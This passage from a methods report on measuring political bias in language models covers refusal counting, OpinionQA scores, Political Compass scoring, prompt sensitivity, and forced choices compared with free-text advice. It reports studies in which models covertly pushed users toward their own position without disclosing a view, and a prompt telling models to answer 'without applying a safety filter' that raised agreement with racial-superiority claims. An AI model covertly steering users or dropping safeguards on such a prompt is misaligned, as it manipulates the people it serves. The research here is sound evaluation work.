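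Sharma and colleagues reported the refusals separately, but Llama's scores cover only the 610 women for whom it completed the questionnaire at least once. Leaving out the other 17 of the 627 women can hardly change the overall average, but it could distort the result for a small group, such as teenagers, if many of the 17 belonged to it. The questionnaire asks about personal experience, so the refusal rates may not carry over to questions about abortion policy. The other five models' results also suggest that models do not generally refuse repeatedly in this way. A researcher who uses personas should still count refusals for each group before comparing the groups' answers.

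### What to report

Researchers should publish the number of replies of each kind, separately for each model and prompt. If the test varies the topic, user or persona, they should also publish separate counts for each variation, since a total can hide the fact that a model answers one group and declines to answer another. They should define each kind of reply beside the counts, especially replies that describe both sides.

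The table below uses invented numbers for one model's answers to Pew's abortion question, with and without the instruction "Answer only with the label".

| | No forcing instruction | With forcing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal" (A or B) | 36 | 118 |
| "Illegal" (C or D) | 12 | 46 |
| Refusal: declines to give an opinion | 40 | 24 |
| Neutral reply: engages but takes no side | 14 | 2 |
| Both sides presented, no choice | 92 | 4 |
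| Opt-out option chosen | Not offered | Not offered |
| Empty or unreadable reply | 6 | 6 |
| All replies | 200 | 200 |
| Share that picked an option | 24% | 82% |
| "Legal" as a share of answers | 75% | 72% |
| "Legal" as a share of all replies, lowest and highest | 18% and 94% | 59% and 77% |

Dropping the non-answers would give 75% and 72%, and the two prompts would seem to produce the same result. With the forcing instruction, "legal" has a majority even in the worst case. Without it, the model most often presents both sides, and its 48 answers are too few to show which option it would pick if it always chose.

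## Turning many answers into a score

Researchers usually summarize a model's answers to a questionnaire as the share on each side, their similarity to a human group's answers, or a position on a political map. Any of these summaries can give the model a political position that has little to do with the content of the questions.

### The share of answers on each side

To calculate a share, the researcher decides which side each answer supports and counts the answers on each side. A model that takes the liberal side on 14 of 20 questions scores 70% liberal. Readers can check the result easily, and non-answers can stay in the total as a separate category.

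The share of liberal answers ignores how strong each answer is, so "legal in all cases" counts the same as "legal in most cases". It also depends on the mix of topics. Suppose a model takes the liberal side on all 10 social questions and on 4 of 10 economic ones. It scores 70%, but at the same rates it would score 55% on a test with 5 social and 15 economic questions. Publishing the share for each topic avoids this problem.

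When the questions come from real votes, the researcher can count how often the model agrees with each party. These totals can be more stable than the individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used Dutch and Norwegian motions and found that smaller models sometimes switched between "for" and "against" when the prompt was reworded, but the overall pattern of agreement with the parties stayed the same.

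### Closeness to a human group

OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, is the best-known example of this approach. It takes its questions from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, along with the answers of 60 American groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. They read the first-token probability of each answer label, set "Refused" aside and rescaled the rest.

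They then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the model's answers were from a group's. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 1% of the answers to the next option counts as 1 point, and moving them two options counts as 2. If everyone in a group chose "legal in all cases", a model that always chose "legal in most cases" would be closer to the group than one that always chose "illegal in all cases". A measure that ignored the order of the options would put both models at the same distance from the group.

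For options on a scale, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. With *k* options:

closeness = 1 − distance / (*k* − 1)

The table applies this to the abortion question. The public's figures are Pew's from January 2026, rescaled to exclude the 2% who gave no answer. The model is hypothetical and picks A 20% of the time, B 60%, C 15% and D 5%.

| Running total | Public | Invented model | Gap |
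|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2% | 20% | 3.2 points |
| A or B | 60.6% | 80% | 19.4 points |
| A, B or C | 88.9% | 95% | 6.1 points |

The distance is 28.7 points, or 0.287. Dividing this by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a closeness of 0.90. OpinionQA averages closeness over all the questions.

The invented model's score of 0.90 is slightly lower than the 0.91 a respondent would get by splitting evenly between the four options. Always picking B gets 0.75, and even always picking D, the worst possible match, gets 0.42. The even split scores well without containing any information about abortion, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to resemble the groups with the most evenly spread answers. The measure also treats a move from A to B the same as a move from B to C, although only the second changes sides on abortion.

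### What OpinionQA found

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's assistant models were closer to liberals, graduates and people on high incomes than to other groups, but the differences were small. For example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people.

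This model scored poorly with every group partly because its answers were so uniform. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while people within a group disagree. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with the most common answers in each group, it came close to liberals and moderates. A low closeness score can therefore mean that a model disagrees with most of a group, or that it agrees with them but its answers vary less than the group's do.

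Telling the models to answer as a member of a group usually brought them somewhat closer to that group, but did not remove the differences between groups. The group a model was closest to also varied by topic. It matched the model's closest group overall on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options mattered. They shuffled each question's options once, used the same new order for every model, and concluded that the overall trends remained. The ranking of the groups stayed mostly the same, but the scores changed by more than some of the reported gaps between groups. Text-davinci-002 originally scored 0.767 for closeness to liberals and 0.734 for closeness to very conservative people, a gap of 0.033. After the shuffle, it scored 0.727 and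 0.672, so the score for very conservative people fell by 0.062. The test also used only one new order per question instead of averaging over several.

### A position on a map

The usual map comes from the Political Compass Test, whose makers keep the scoring formula secret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 randomly completed tests to the website and recording the scores. They fitted a formula to 322 of the tests, and it predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points on the 20-point scales.

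The formula adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each answer. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. When answers are chosen at random, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points for the economic score and 1.2 for the social score.

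Researchers also have to decide which answer to enter. Suppose a model gives the strongest left-wing answer to every economic statement with 60% probability and the strongest right-wing answer with 40% probability. Weighting the answers by their probabilities gives an economic score of about −2. Entering only the most likely answer gives −10, the far-left end of the scale.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) averaged over both option orders, scored the most likely answer, and placed GPT-4.1 at −8.38 on the economic scale and −8.10 on the social one. Debevc and colleagues weighted answers by probability and placed Gemma 3 12B at −2.73 on the economic scale. GPT-4.1 may well be further to the left, but we can't tell how much further from these scores because the scoring methods differ.

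### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc and colleagues tested eight downloadable models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They varied the following parts of the prompt:

- the language, of which there were 14
- the introduction, if any, such as the test's own disclaimer
- the wording of the instruction
- whether the statement or the options came first
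- the type of label, such as capital letters or numbers
- the order of the answers and of the labels

These choices allow 13,440 combinations, or 134,400 with the personas the models played in some runs. Testing them all was impractical, so the researchers drew 300 for each model and persona. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws so that each setting appears a planned number of times. Each language, for example, appeared in about 21 of the 300. They ran all 62 statements with each sampled combination, and repeated the process with two compressed versions of each model.

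They then divided the variation in the scores into two parts:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

Here *C* is the score on one scale and *s* is one version of the prompt. The term E[Var(*C* | *s*)] is answer randomness, or how much the score varies when the researcher repeats the same prompt, averaged over all the prompts. The term Var(E[*C* | *s*]) is prompt sensitivity, or how much the average score differs from one prompt to another.

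In an invented example, a model's score averages −2 with one wording and −4 with another, and has a variance of 1 with each, so answer randomness is 1. The two averages each lie 1 point from their midpoint of −3, so prompt sensitivity is also 1. The total variance is 2, and a researcher who used only one of the wordings would miss half of it.

Debevc and colleagues split prompt sensitivity further:

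Var(E[*C* | *s*]) ≈ σ₁² + … + σ_K² + σ_res²

Each term from σ₁² to σ_K² is the variance due to one factor, such as language, and σ_res² is the variance that the factors do not explain separately. The split is approximate because 300 draws are too few to isolate the effect of every combination of factors. For instance, a language might have an effect only when the labels are numeric.

### What moved the scores

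Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the labels and the arrangement of the options also changed the scores, while compressing the models had the smallest effect. Nearly all these effects were statistically significant in the seven models above 1 billion parameters. But with 5,400 prompt configurations per model, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so the size of the effects is more informative.

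A shift of 0.8 points is small compared with the shifts caused by telling a model to play a role. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic scale to +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and to −7.42 as a Marxist. Changing the language is therefore unlikely to turn a clearly left-wing score into a right-wing one, but it could easily reverse the order of two models half a point apart.

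One introduction, which told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When models wrote an answer before choosing, the introduction moved their social scores towards the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On a four-point scale, average agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps, and agreement that astrology explains many things rose by 1.20. The models seem to have become more inclined to agree with whatever they read, including claims with no political content.

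Debevc and colleagues also compared, in English, choosing a label directly with writing a free-text answer and then choosing the label that fitted it. Writing first moved the average score 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, but the uncertainty between models was large enough to include no change. The shifts were clearer for the Qwen models with reasoning turned on, at 1.91 and 1.54 points.

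These comparisons use only 12 matching prompts per model. Reasoning alone probably does not explain most of the 1.91-point difference, since turning it on moved the Qwen models' economic scores for written answers by only 0.33 points. Whatever the cause, scores from written answers and direct choices belong in separate columns.

### Scores from answers without content

Suppose a model ignores the statements and always picks the first answer, which is "strongly disagree" in the standard order. Debevc and colleagues report that it would score 0.0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, a social score that looks clearly authoritarian.

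The size of that score comes from how the test words its statements. Agreeing is the left-wing answer to nine of the economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other nine, so disagreeing with all 18 cancels out. The social statements split 31 to 12, which leaves a surplus of 19 in one direction. An extreme answer to one of them is worth about 0.235 points (half of 0.47), so the surplus moves the score by about 4.5 points.

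The direction is less certain. In the same study, the introduction that made models readier to agree moved them towards the authoritarian end. Röttger and colleagues found that when models switched from agreeing to disagreeing, most of their changes on the social scale were towards the libertarian end. Both results suggest that a model that always agrees should score as authoritarian and one that always disagrees as libertarian. In either case, the model gets a political position more than 4 points from the centre without responding to the content of any statement.

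Random answers produce the opposite mistake, because over many runs they average zero on both scales and make the model look moderate. About one in three single random tests, however, would land more than 2 points to the left or right of the centre. Averaging over answer orders also moves a model that always picks the first answer to the centre, so its score wrongly suggests moderate views instead of extreme ones.

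To distinguish a moderate model from one that ignores the statements, Debevc and colleagues counted how often the model's most likely answer was a "strongly" answer, and how often it pointed left on economic statements or libertarian on social ones. Random answers would give 50% on both measures.

| Model | "Strongly" answers (economic, social) | Left or libertarian answers (economic, social) |
|---|---|---|
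| Gemma 3 1B | 79%, 78% | 50%, 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61%, 57% | 71%, 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to answer as a centrist | 21%, 26% | 64%, 71% |

Gemma 3 1B chose "strongly" for nearly four statements in five, which a moderate person would not do, but it scored near the centre because its strong answers cancelled out. When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B gave much milder answers, but most of them were still in the same direction as before.

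Even a model that responds to every statement and scores zero is not necessarily close to average opinion. The test dates from 2001, and there is no reason to assume its centre matches the centre of public opinion in any particular country today.

### Why 100 repeats can mislead

Researchers often repeat a questionnaire to show that a score is stable. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same questions 100 times, shuffling them each time, and found a bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the United Kingdom. Repeating the questions shows how much the answers vary by chance, and shuffling them keeps the result from depending on a single question order, but neither shows what the score would have been with a different instruction.

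Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of one prompt, and that changing the wording shifts its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. With *V* wordings and *R* runs of each:

standard error = √(1² / *V* + 1.5² / (*V* × *R*))

The table shows three ways to spend 100 runs. The margins are 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% range.

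| Design | Margin if the researcher ignores wording | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | ±0.3 | ±2.0 |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | ±0.3 | ±0.7 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | ±0.3 | ±0.4 |

The researcher who repeated one prompt would report a margin of 0.3 points when the true margin is about 2 points, nearly seven times as wide. A thousand more runs would narrow the reported margin, but the true one would stay at about 2 points. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which studies models that label tweets, expresses this kind of problem as a design effect, the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. The design effect in the first row of the table is about 45.

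*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same problem in real data. In tasks where models judged safety or political leaning, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the correct ones. With votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge contained the correct value less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

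The choice of questions is also a source of error. A claim about a model's score on the Political Compass Test covers only the test's 62 statements, but a claim that the model leans left in general treats them as a sample of the many statements the test could have used. A model that takes the liberal side on 14 of 20 questions scores 70%. If those questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce it.

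A confidence interval may not measure the uncertainty a reader has in mind. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gives an average economic score of −3.69 for 24 models on the Political Compass Test, with a confidence interval from −4.39 to −3.00. That interval reflects differences between the models and does not cover a change that would shift all their scores together, such as a new instruction.

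### Sampling wordings, orders and questions

Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before using the rest of the budget. On a factual exam, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for under 3%. Asking everything three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then more wordings. On a safety test, the choice of model to judge the replies accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. These shares will differ for political questions, but the second result suggests that relying on a single classifier to read free text is risky.

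Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from the program that reads its answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared model rankings on a science exam under different prompts. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 when simple rules scored the answers and 0.92 when a language model did. Researchers should therefore check how the answers are read before attributing the sensitivity to the model.

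For a questionnaire on contested policy, a sound design takes these steps:

1. Decide what the claim covers. A claim about English-speaking users needs English prompts, and an average over 14 languages would not answer it. Report deliberate choices, such as the language or the reasoning setting, separately.
2. Prepare many wordings with the same meaning. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) generated 50 paraphrases of each question automatically, and shows an answer changing from "no" to "yes" between two nearly identical prompts. A person should check that the paraphrases have not changed the question.
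3. Run a pilot with a few questions, several wordings, both option orders and two or three repeats. Then put the money where the scores vary most.
4. Use a new combination of wording and order for each run, and make sure that each order appears equally often.
5. Calculate a score for each wording, and base the margin of error on the differences between those scores. For a claim that goes beyond the questionnaire, also draw new sets of questions at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score each time.
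6. Give every model the same combinations and calculate the difference between models within each one. A wording that moves two models equally then has no effect on the comparison.
7. Besides the imaginary respondent who always agrees, score one that always picks the first option and one that answers at random. Print their scores beside the models'.

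## Comparing forced answers with what models write and advise

A questionnaire score describes only how a model answers questionnaires, but a person who raises abortion with a chatbot may want an essay, an explanation of the law or help deciding how to vote. The last step of the procedure is therefore to check whether the forced answers predict what the model writes in such cases. There is reason to doubt that they do. The two old models that Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested in 2024 reversed about a third of their answers in free text, and Barmettler's models leaned left on a questionnaire but not in referendums.

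### Forced picks and advice on policy

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They gave six models 220 questions that have no correct answer, 50 of them on public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Each question had two opposed positions. They first asked each model six times per question which side it would take if it had to choose, varying which position came first. The models replied in free text, so this was a forced choice without option labels.

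They then made three kinds of request in fresh conversations:

- advocacy, which asks for the strongest argument for one position
- a hypothetical, in which the user has been asked the question, leans towards one position and wants help thinking it through
- advice, in which the user has to make the decision personally

Each request had two versions, one for each position. Two judge models scored the replies from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score supports the side the model had picked when forced. Each pair of replies gives two numbers:

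own influence = (score when the user agrees with the pick + score when the user disagrees) / 2

ask influence = (score when the user agrees with the pick − score when the user disagrees) / 2

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model picks "legal" when forced to choose on abortion. Its reply to a user who leans towards "legal" scores +3, and its reply to a user who leans the other way scores −1. The model's own influence is 1 and its ask influence is 2, so it mostly follows the user but tilts both replies towards its pick.

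When asked to argue a side, every model did so almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87 out of 4. The models differed more on the hypothetical requests. The table shows the results for the policy questions. The average replies in the third and fourth columns are the sum and difference of the two published influences.

| Model | Strength of the forced pick | Reply to a user who agrees with the pick | Reply to a user who disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
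|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.4 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.8 | +3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | +2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.7 | +3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.0 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |

For Ministral, GPT and Qwen, the user's opinion predicts the model's reply well, but the model's forced answer barely predicts it. Muse took sides almost as strongly as Grok when forced to choose, but almost none of that leaning appeared in its replies.

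Grok is the exception. On student debt, all its replies began with "No", whichever side the user favoured. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which is a little too strong. Its average reply to users who disagreed was close to neutral, and it nearly always reached a verdict, so its replies probably supported those users' side on a fair number of questions.

Muse and Sonnet look almost the same in the last three columns, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A reader who looked only at the advice would miss this difference, and one who looked only at the forced choices might conclude that Muse and Grok treat users alike.

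### What the forced pick does predict

The models pushed their own side least on policy, and more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas. Across all five subjects (policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI), the models' hypothetical replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when that position went against the model's forced pick, and 16% of the time when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own.

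Pradhan and colleagues also found some evidence inside the three models that anyone can download. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether the user's position matches the model's forced pick. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user. Shifting the internal numbers against the pick reversed the lean of Ministral's and Qwen's replies but barely changed Muse's. A random shift of the same size did not reverse the lean.

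The question format therefore does not fully explain these models' forced picks. The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, so the better evidence for that model comes from a push half as strong, which left 96% of the replies usable and moved them in the same direction. The study used one English wording for each kind of request, and the user always stated a leaning, so it does not show how the models advise undecided users. Nobody compared the judges' scores with human scores.

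Two other studies paired a questionnaire with a different task. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found that models' questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their errors in classifying political bias, though this does not rule out a link. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that used a candidate test from the 2022 election and also asked chatbots whom to vote for. The most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties.

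### Three ways of reacting to the same post

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used what politicians actually write. They collected 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from ruling parties and half from the opposition. A model reacted to each post in three ways:

- It answered five multiple-choice questions, such as whether it agreed with the post or supported it. The options were "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure".
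- It wrote a reply to the politician.
- It wrote a comment to go with the post when sharing it.

A second model, Gemma 3 27B, read the replies and comments and gave them the same four labels.

The comparison of methods covers 2,000 cases from one small model, Gemma 3 12B. The researchers set aside 540 cases in which fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. In the other 1,460, the multiple-choice answer matched the reply 59.8% of the time and the comment 55.4% of the time. All three matched in 48.9% of cases. The paper also reports a second figure for multiple choice and comments, 75.8%, but this is almost certainly the figure for replies and comments.

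The two kinds of writing seem to have agreed with each other much more than either did with multiple choice, perhaps partly because one judge labelled both. The mismatch with multiple choice is still large when the multiple-choice answers were fairly consistent.

Many of these mismatches were mild. A difference between "support" and "neutral" counts as a disagreement, just as one between "support" and "oppose" does. Two people read 90 answers from 30 of the conflicting cases and found 22 that took a side only weakly or with reservations. In ten, the model had reacted to a side issue instead of the post's main claim. They found only three errors by the judge. In an earlier check, however, the judge had mislabelled 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments, so its errors may account for more of the disagreement than the later sample suggests.

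The study also found acquiescence in DictaLM, an Israeli model that never consistently opposed posts from any political group in the five countries reported. Acquiescence can therefore occur even when a test combines multiple choice with free text.

### What models write when nobody asks for an opinion

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) tested how models help with writing, one of the most popular uses of chatbots, instead of asking them survey questions. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from logs of real conversations and narrowed them to 8,700 requests for political writing. Four annotators replaced the subject of each request with a blank but kept its style and spelling mistakes. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the issue.

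They combined the templates with 212 issues from the same logs. Each issue had a neutral version, such as "the legalization of marijuana", and two slanted versions, one calling it a good idea and the other a bad idea. The full set contains 2.49 million prompts, and the experiments used 636,000 of them. A classifier placed each text on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, with a separate label for refusals.

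A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of the texts it writes from neutral prompts receive the same label. The 2025 preprint of *IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, gives detailed results for eight models from late 2024. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69, positive on 67 and negative on 44, and it did not mostly refuse on any issue. Some of the negative stances are to be expected, since 25 of the issues are crimes such as murder or ideologies such as white supremacy. Even without those 25, the model usually took a side on at least 86 issues without being asked to.

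The published version covers ten models. They had very similar stances on most issues, and on a subset of 20 issues they were all closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than Republican voters. Slanted prompts could move the models to either side on most issues, but less easily where the default stance was strong.

A forced choice cannot show any of this, because it requires the model to take a side. IssueBench records how often a side appears when the user has only named a subject. These stances are not quite opinions, since a poem about a subject may be positive because poems often are. IssueBench also did not put the matching forced-choice questions to the same models, so it cannot show whether a questionnaire would have predicted how they write.

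*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used a similar method for 60 issues in English and Chinese. The prompt's language and the developer's country both affected the models' stance, so results for English essays may not hold for Chinese ones.

### How a template can supply the slant

Prompt design also affects the results of writing tasks. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two ways of constructing prompts on six topics: climate change, immigration, AI, and three conflicts (Israel and the Palestinians, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and Israel against Iran). One set of prompts inserted a fixed phrase for the topic into templates, as IssueBench does. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole prompts modelled on real ones. Each set had 2,700 prompts, divided equally between requests for writing, information and opinions.

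Three judge models scored GPT-5.4 mini's replies from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. On prompts meant to be neutral, the average reply was 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts came from templates and 0.07 when Claude had written them. The table shows how far the replies leaned towards urgent climate action and towards Ukraine, the two topics that account for 85% of the difference between the methods.

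| Neutral request | Climate: template | Climate: written by Claude | Ukraine: template | Ukraine: written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.63 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Opinion | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Writing | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.36 | 0.02 |

Chalkidis attributes the gap mainly to the inserted phrases. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" suggests who was at fault, and "the appropriate policy response" to climate change implies that one is needed. The model may have been responding to these hints, like a survey respondent answering a leading question. On the other four topics, the average gap was only about 0.1 points.

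IssueBench may not have the same fault, because Chalkidis took the writing templates from it but wrote new phrases for the topics. It is also uncertain whether Claude's prompts give the truer result, because there is no known correct stance to compare with, and Claude may write more carefully balanced questions than people do. Three people ranked Claude's prompts about as likely as real ones to come from a person, and the templated prompts as less likely, but their rankings agreed only weakly.

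The study also found that the slant depended on the type of request. When Claude's prompts asked for slanted writing, GPT-5.4 mini's texts averaged 1.82 points on the user's side if the user favoured more immigration and 0.85 if the user favoured less. When the prompts asked for information, the average fell to 0.78 for users who favoured more immigration, and the lean towards users who favoured less disappeared. Much of the slant in the requested writing therefore reflects willingness to follow instructions, but that does not explain why the texts leaned further towards users who favoured more immigration.

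### One-sided answers in the Washington Post test

In June 2026, the Washington Post published its test of 30-word answers from six chatbots. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and from Mediaite.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
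| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Forced-choice results leave out the information in the last column. If a researcher subtracted the right-leaning share from the left-leaning one, Grok and Gemini would both score 7 points to the left and seem equally balanced. But Grok gave only one side's arguments in 73% of its answers, while Gemini did so in 7%. A user who asks Grok about one issue will usually get a one-sided answer, and opposite-leaning answers on other issues do little to help that user.

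The percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 questions, which would mean Claude and Grok differ by one left-leaning answer. The 30-word limit probably also affects the results, because it leaves little room for a second side. GPT-5.5 may be less one-sided in the longer answers people usually get. The Decoder also objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

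### Ratings by 10,007 Americans

The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had the public judge which answers were slanted, rather than a reporter as in the Post's test. They put 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them.

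In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The average perceived slant of Google's models, and of DeepSeek's, was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and rated their quality higher.

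These ratings measure how an answer comes across, which depends on its tone and omissions as well as its conclusion. One model from Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families. A forced choice would have recorded only "abolish", both for this answer and for one that set out the case for executions fairly before rejecting it.

Perceived slant is a limited measure of bias, because people may see a correct statement as slanted or accept a false one as neutral. Hall grants Harrison both points and adds that large surveys like this cost too much to run regularly. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a later round, in late summer 2025, raters placed Grok furthest to the left. A year later, Grok 4.7 mostly named Republicans when Convovo asked it to choose candidates. Neither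 result refutes the other, since the versions and tasks differ, but anyone describing "Grok's politics" needs to specify the version and task.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI published its test in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November. Hall notes that OpenAI scores five kinds of bias separately, so a model that rarely voices personal opinions can still score badly for covering one side more fully. Anthropic's test compares the help a model gives each side on matching requests. It also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic released the test for others to use.

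OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to avoid multiple choice. OpenAI considers quizzes unrealistic, and a forced choice would require the kind of opinion that its test counts as a fault. Anthropic wants to know whether Claude helps both sides equally well, which requires comparing a text written for each side. Claude's choice of "legal in most cases" doesn't show how well it would write a speech for an opponent of abortion.

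Hall mainly criticizes the companies for using their own models to grade the replies. A model may share the bias it is supposed to detect, and in Hall's research, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the American public. People who distrust a company are also unlikely to be convinced when its own model gives it a passing grade.

The tests' second weakness, which became clearer in 2026, is that they do not measure how a model advises people. Anthropic told the Post that it tests extensively for bias before every launch. But the advocacy requests in the study by Pradhan and colleagues closely resemble Anthropic's matched requests, and all six models passed them easily. The same six models split into three groups when users wanted help thinking through a policy question. A test that every model passes can still catch a faulty new version.

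### The case for forced choice

Defenders of forced choice can point out that free text moves many of the same problems to the scoring, because the stance assigned to a text depends on the scoring rules. Röttger and colleagues told their IssueBench classifier to record a side if a text overwhelmingly favoured it. Chalkidis lowered the threshold from about 90% to 75%, because a text that was 80% favourable could otherwise count as neutral. The same essays would look more partisan under the second rule, a problem that lettered answers avoid because they need no such threshold.

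The two model judges used by Pradhan and colleagues had a correlation of 0.98, but judges that agree can still be wrong, because two models may make the same mistakes. IssueBench did check its classifier against 500 texts labelled by people. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77, or 0.88 when "only positive" was merged with "mostly positive" and "only negative" with "mostly negative". It almost never confused a positive text with a negative one.

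Free text also costs more, and a judge then has to read it. The preprint of IssueBench collected five texts for each of its 636,000 prompts, or 3.18 million per model. If each text were 500 tokens long, that would cost about $64,000 per model at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Most studies need far fewer texts. The published version found that using fewer templates hardly changed the results for each issue, and a researcher studying only abortion needs one issue instead of 212.

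The prompt effects in Chalkidis's study are as large as many of those in multiple-choice tests. Replacing the templates with prompts written by Claude moved neutral essays about climate change by 1.5 points on a four-point range. Researchers can easily reorder a list of options to cancel the effect of their order, but they have no equally simple way to cancel the slant of a phrase like "the Russian invasion".

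Forced answers are not good predictors of what a model writes in an essay, but they are useful for comparing the model with the public on an identical question and as a reference point for other tests. Pradhan and colleagues, for example, had to force each model to pick a side before they could measure how far it pulled users towards that side.

### Which method suits which question

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable method | What to control |
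|---|---|---|
| How a model's answers compare with the public's | The poll's own question | Order, labels and non-answers |
| Whether a model takes sides in essays on a neutrally named subject | Many writing requests, sorted by stance | The phrase that names the subject, and the classifier |
| Whether short answers leave out one side | Open questions, coded as one-sided or balanced | The length limit and the coding rules |
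| Whether a model helps both sides equally well | Matching requests from opposite sides | The judge's own slant |
| Whether a model steers people who want advice | Paired requests from users who lean each way, plus a forced pick | The wording, and the lack of undecided users |
| Whether the public finds a model biased | Anonymous ratings by people from all parties | The mix of raters, and the difference between slant and error |

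A small study can combine several of these. For abortion, a researcher could ask Pew's question in both directions and then send these three prompts, each in several wordings and a fresh conversation:

```
Write a short article about abortion law.

My state is voting on whether abortion should be legal.
I am leaning towards yes. Help me think this through.

My state is voting on whether abortion should be legal.
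I am leaning towards no. Help me think this through.
```

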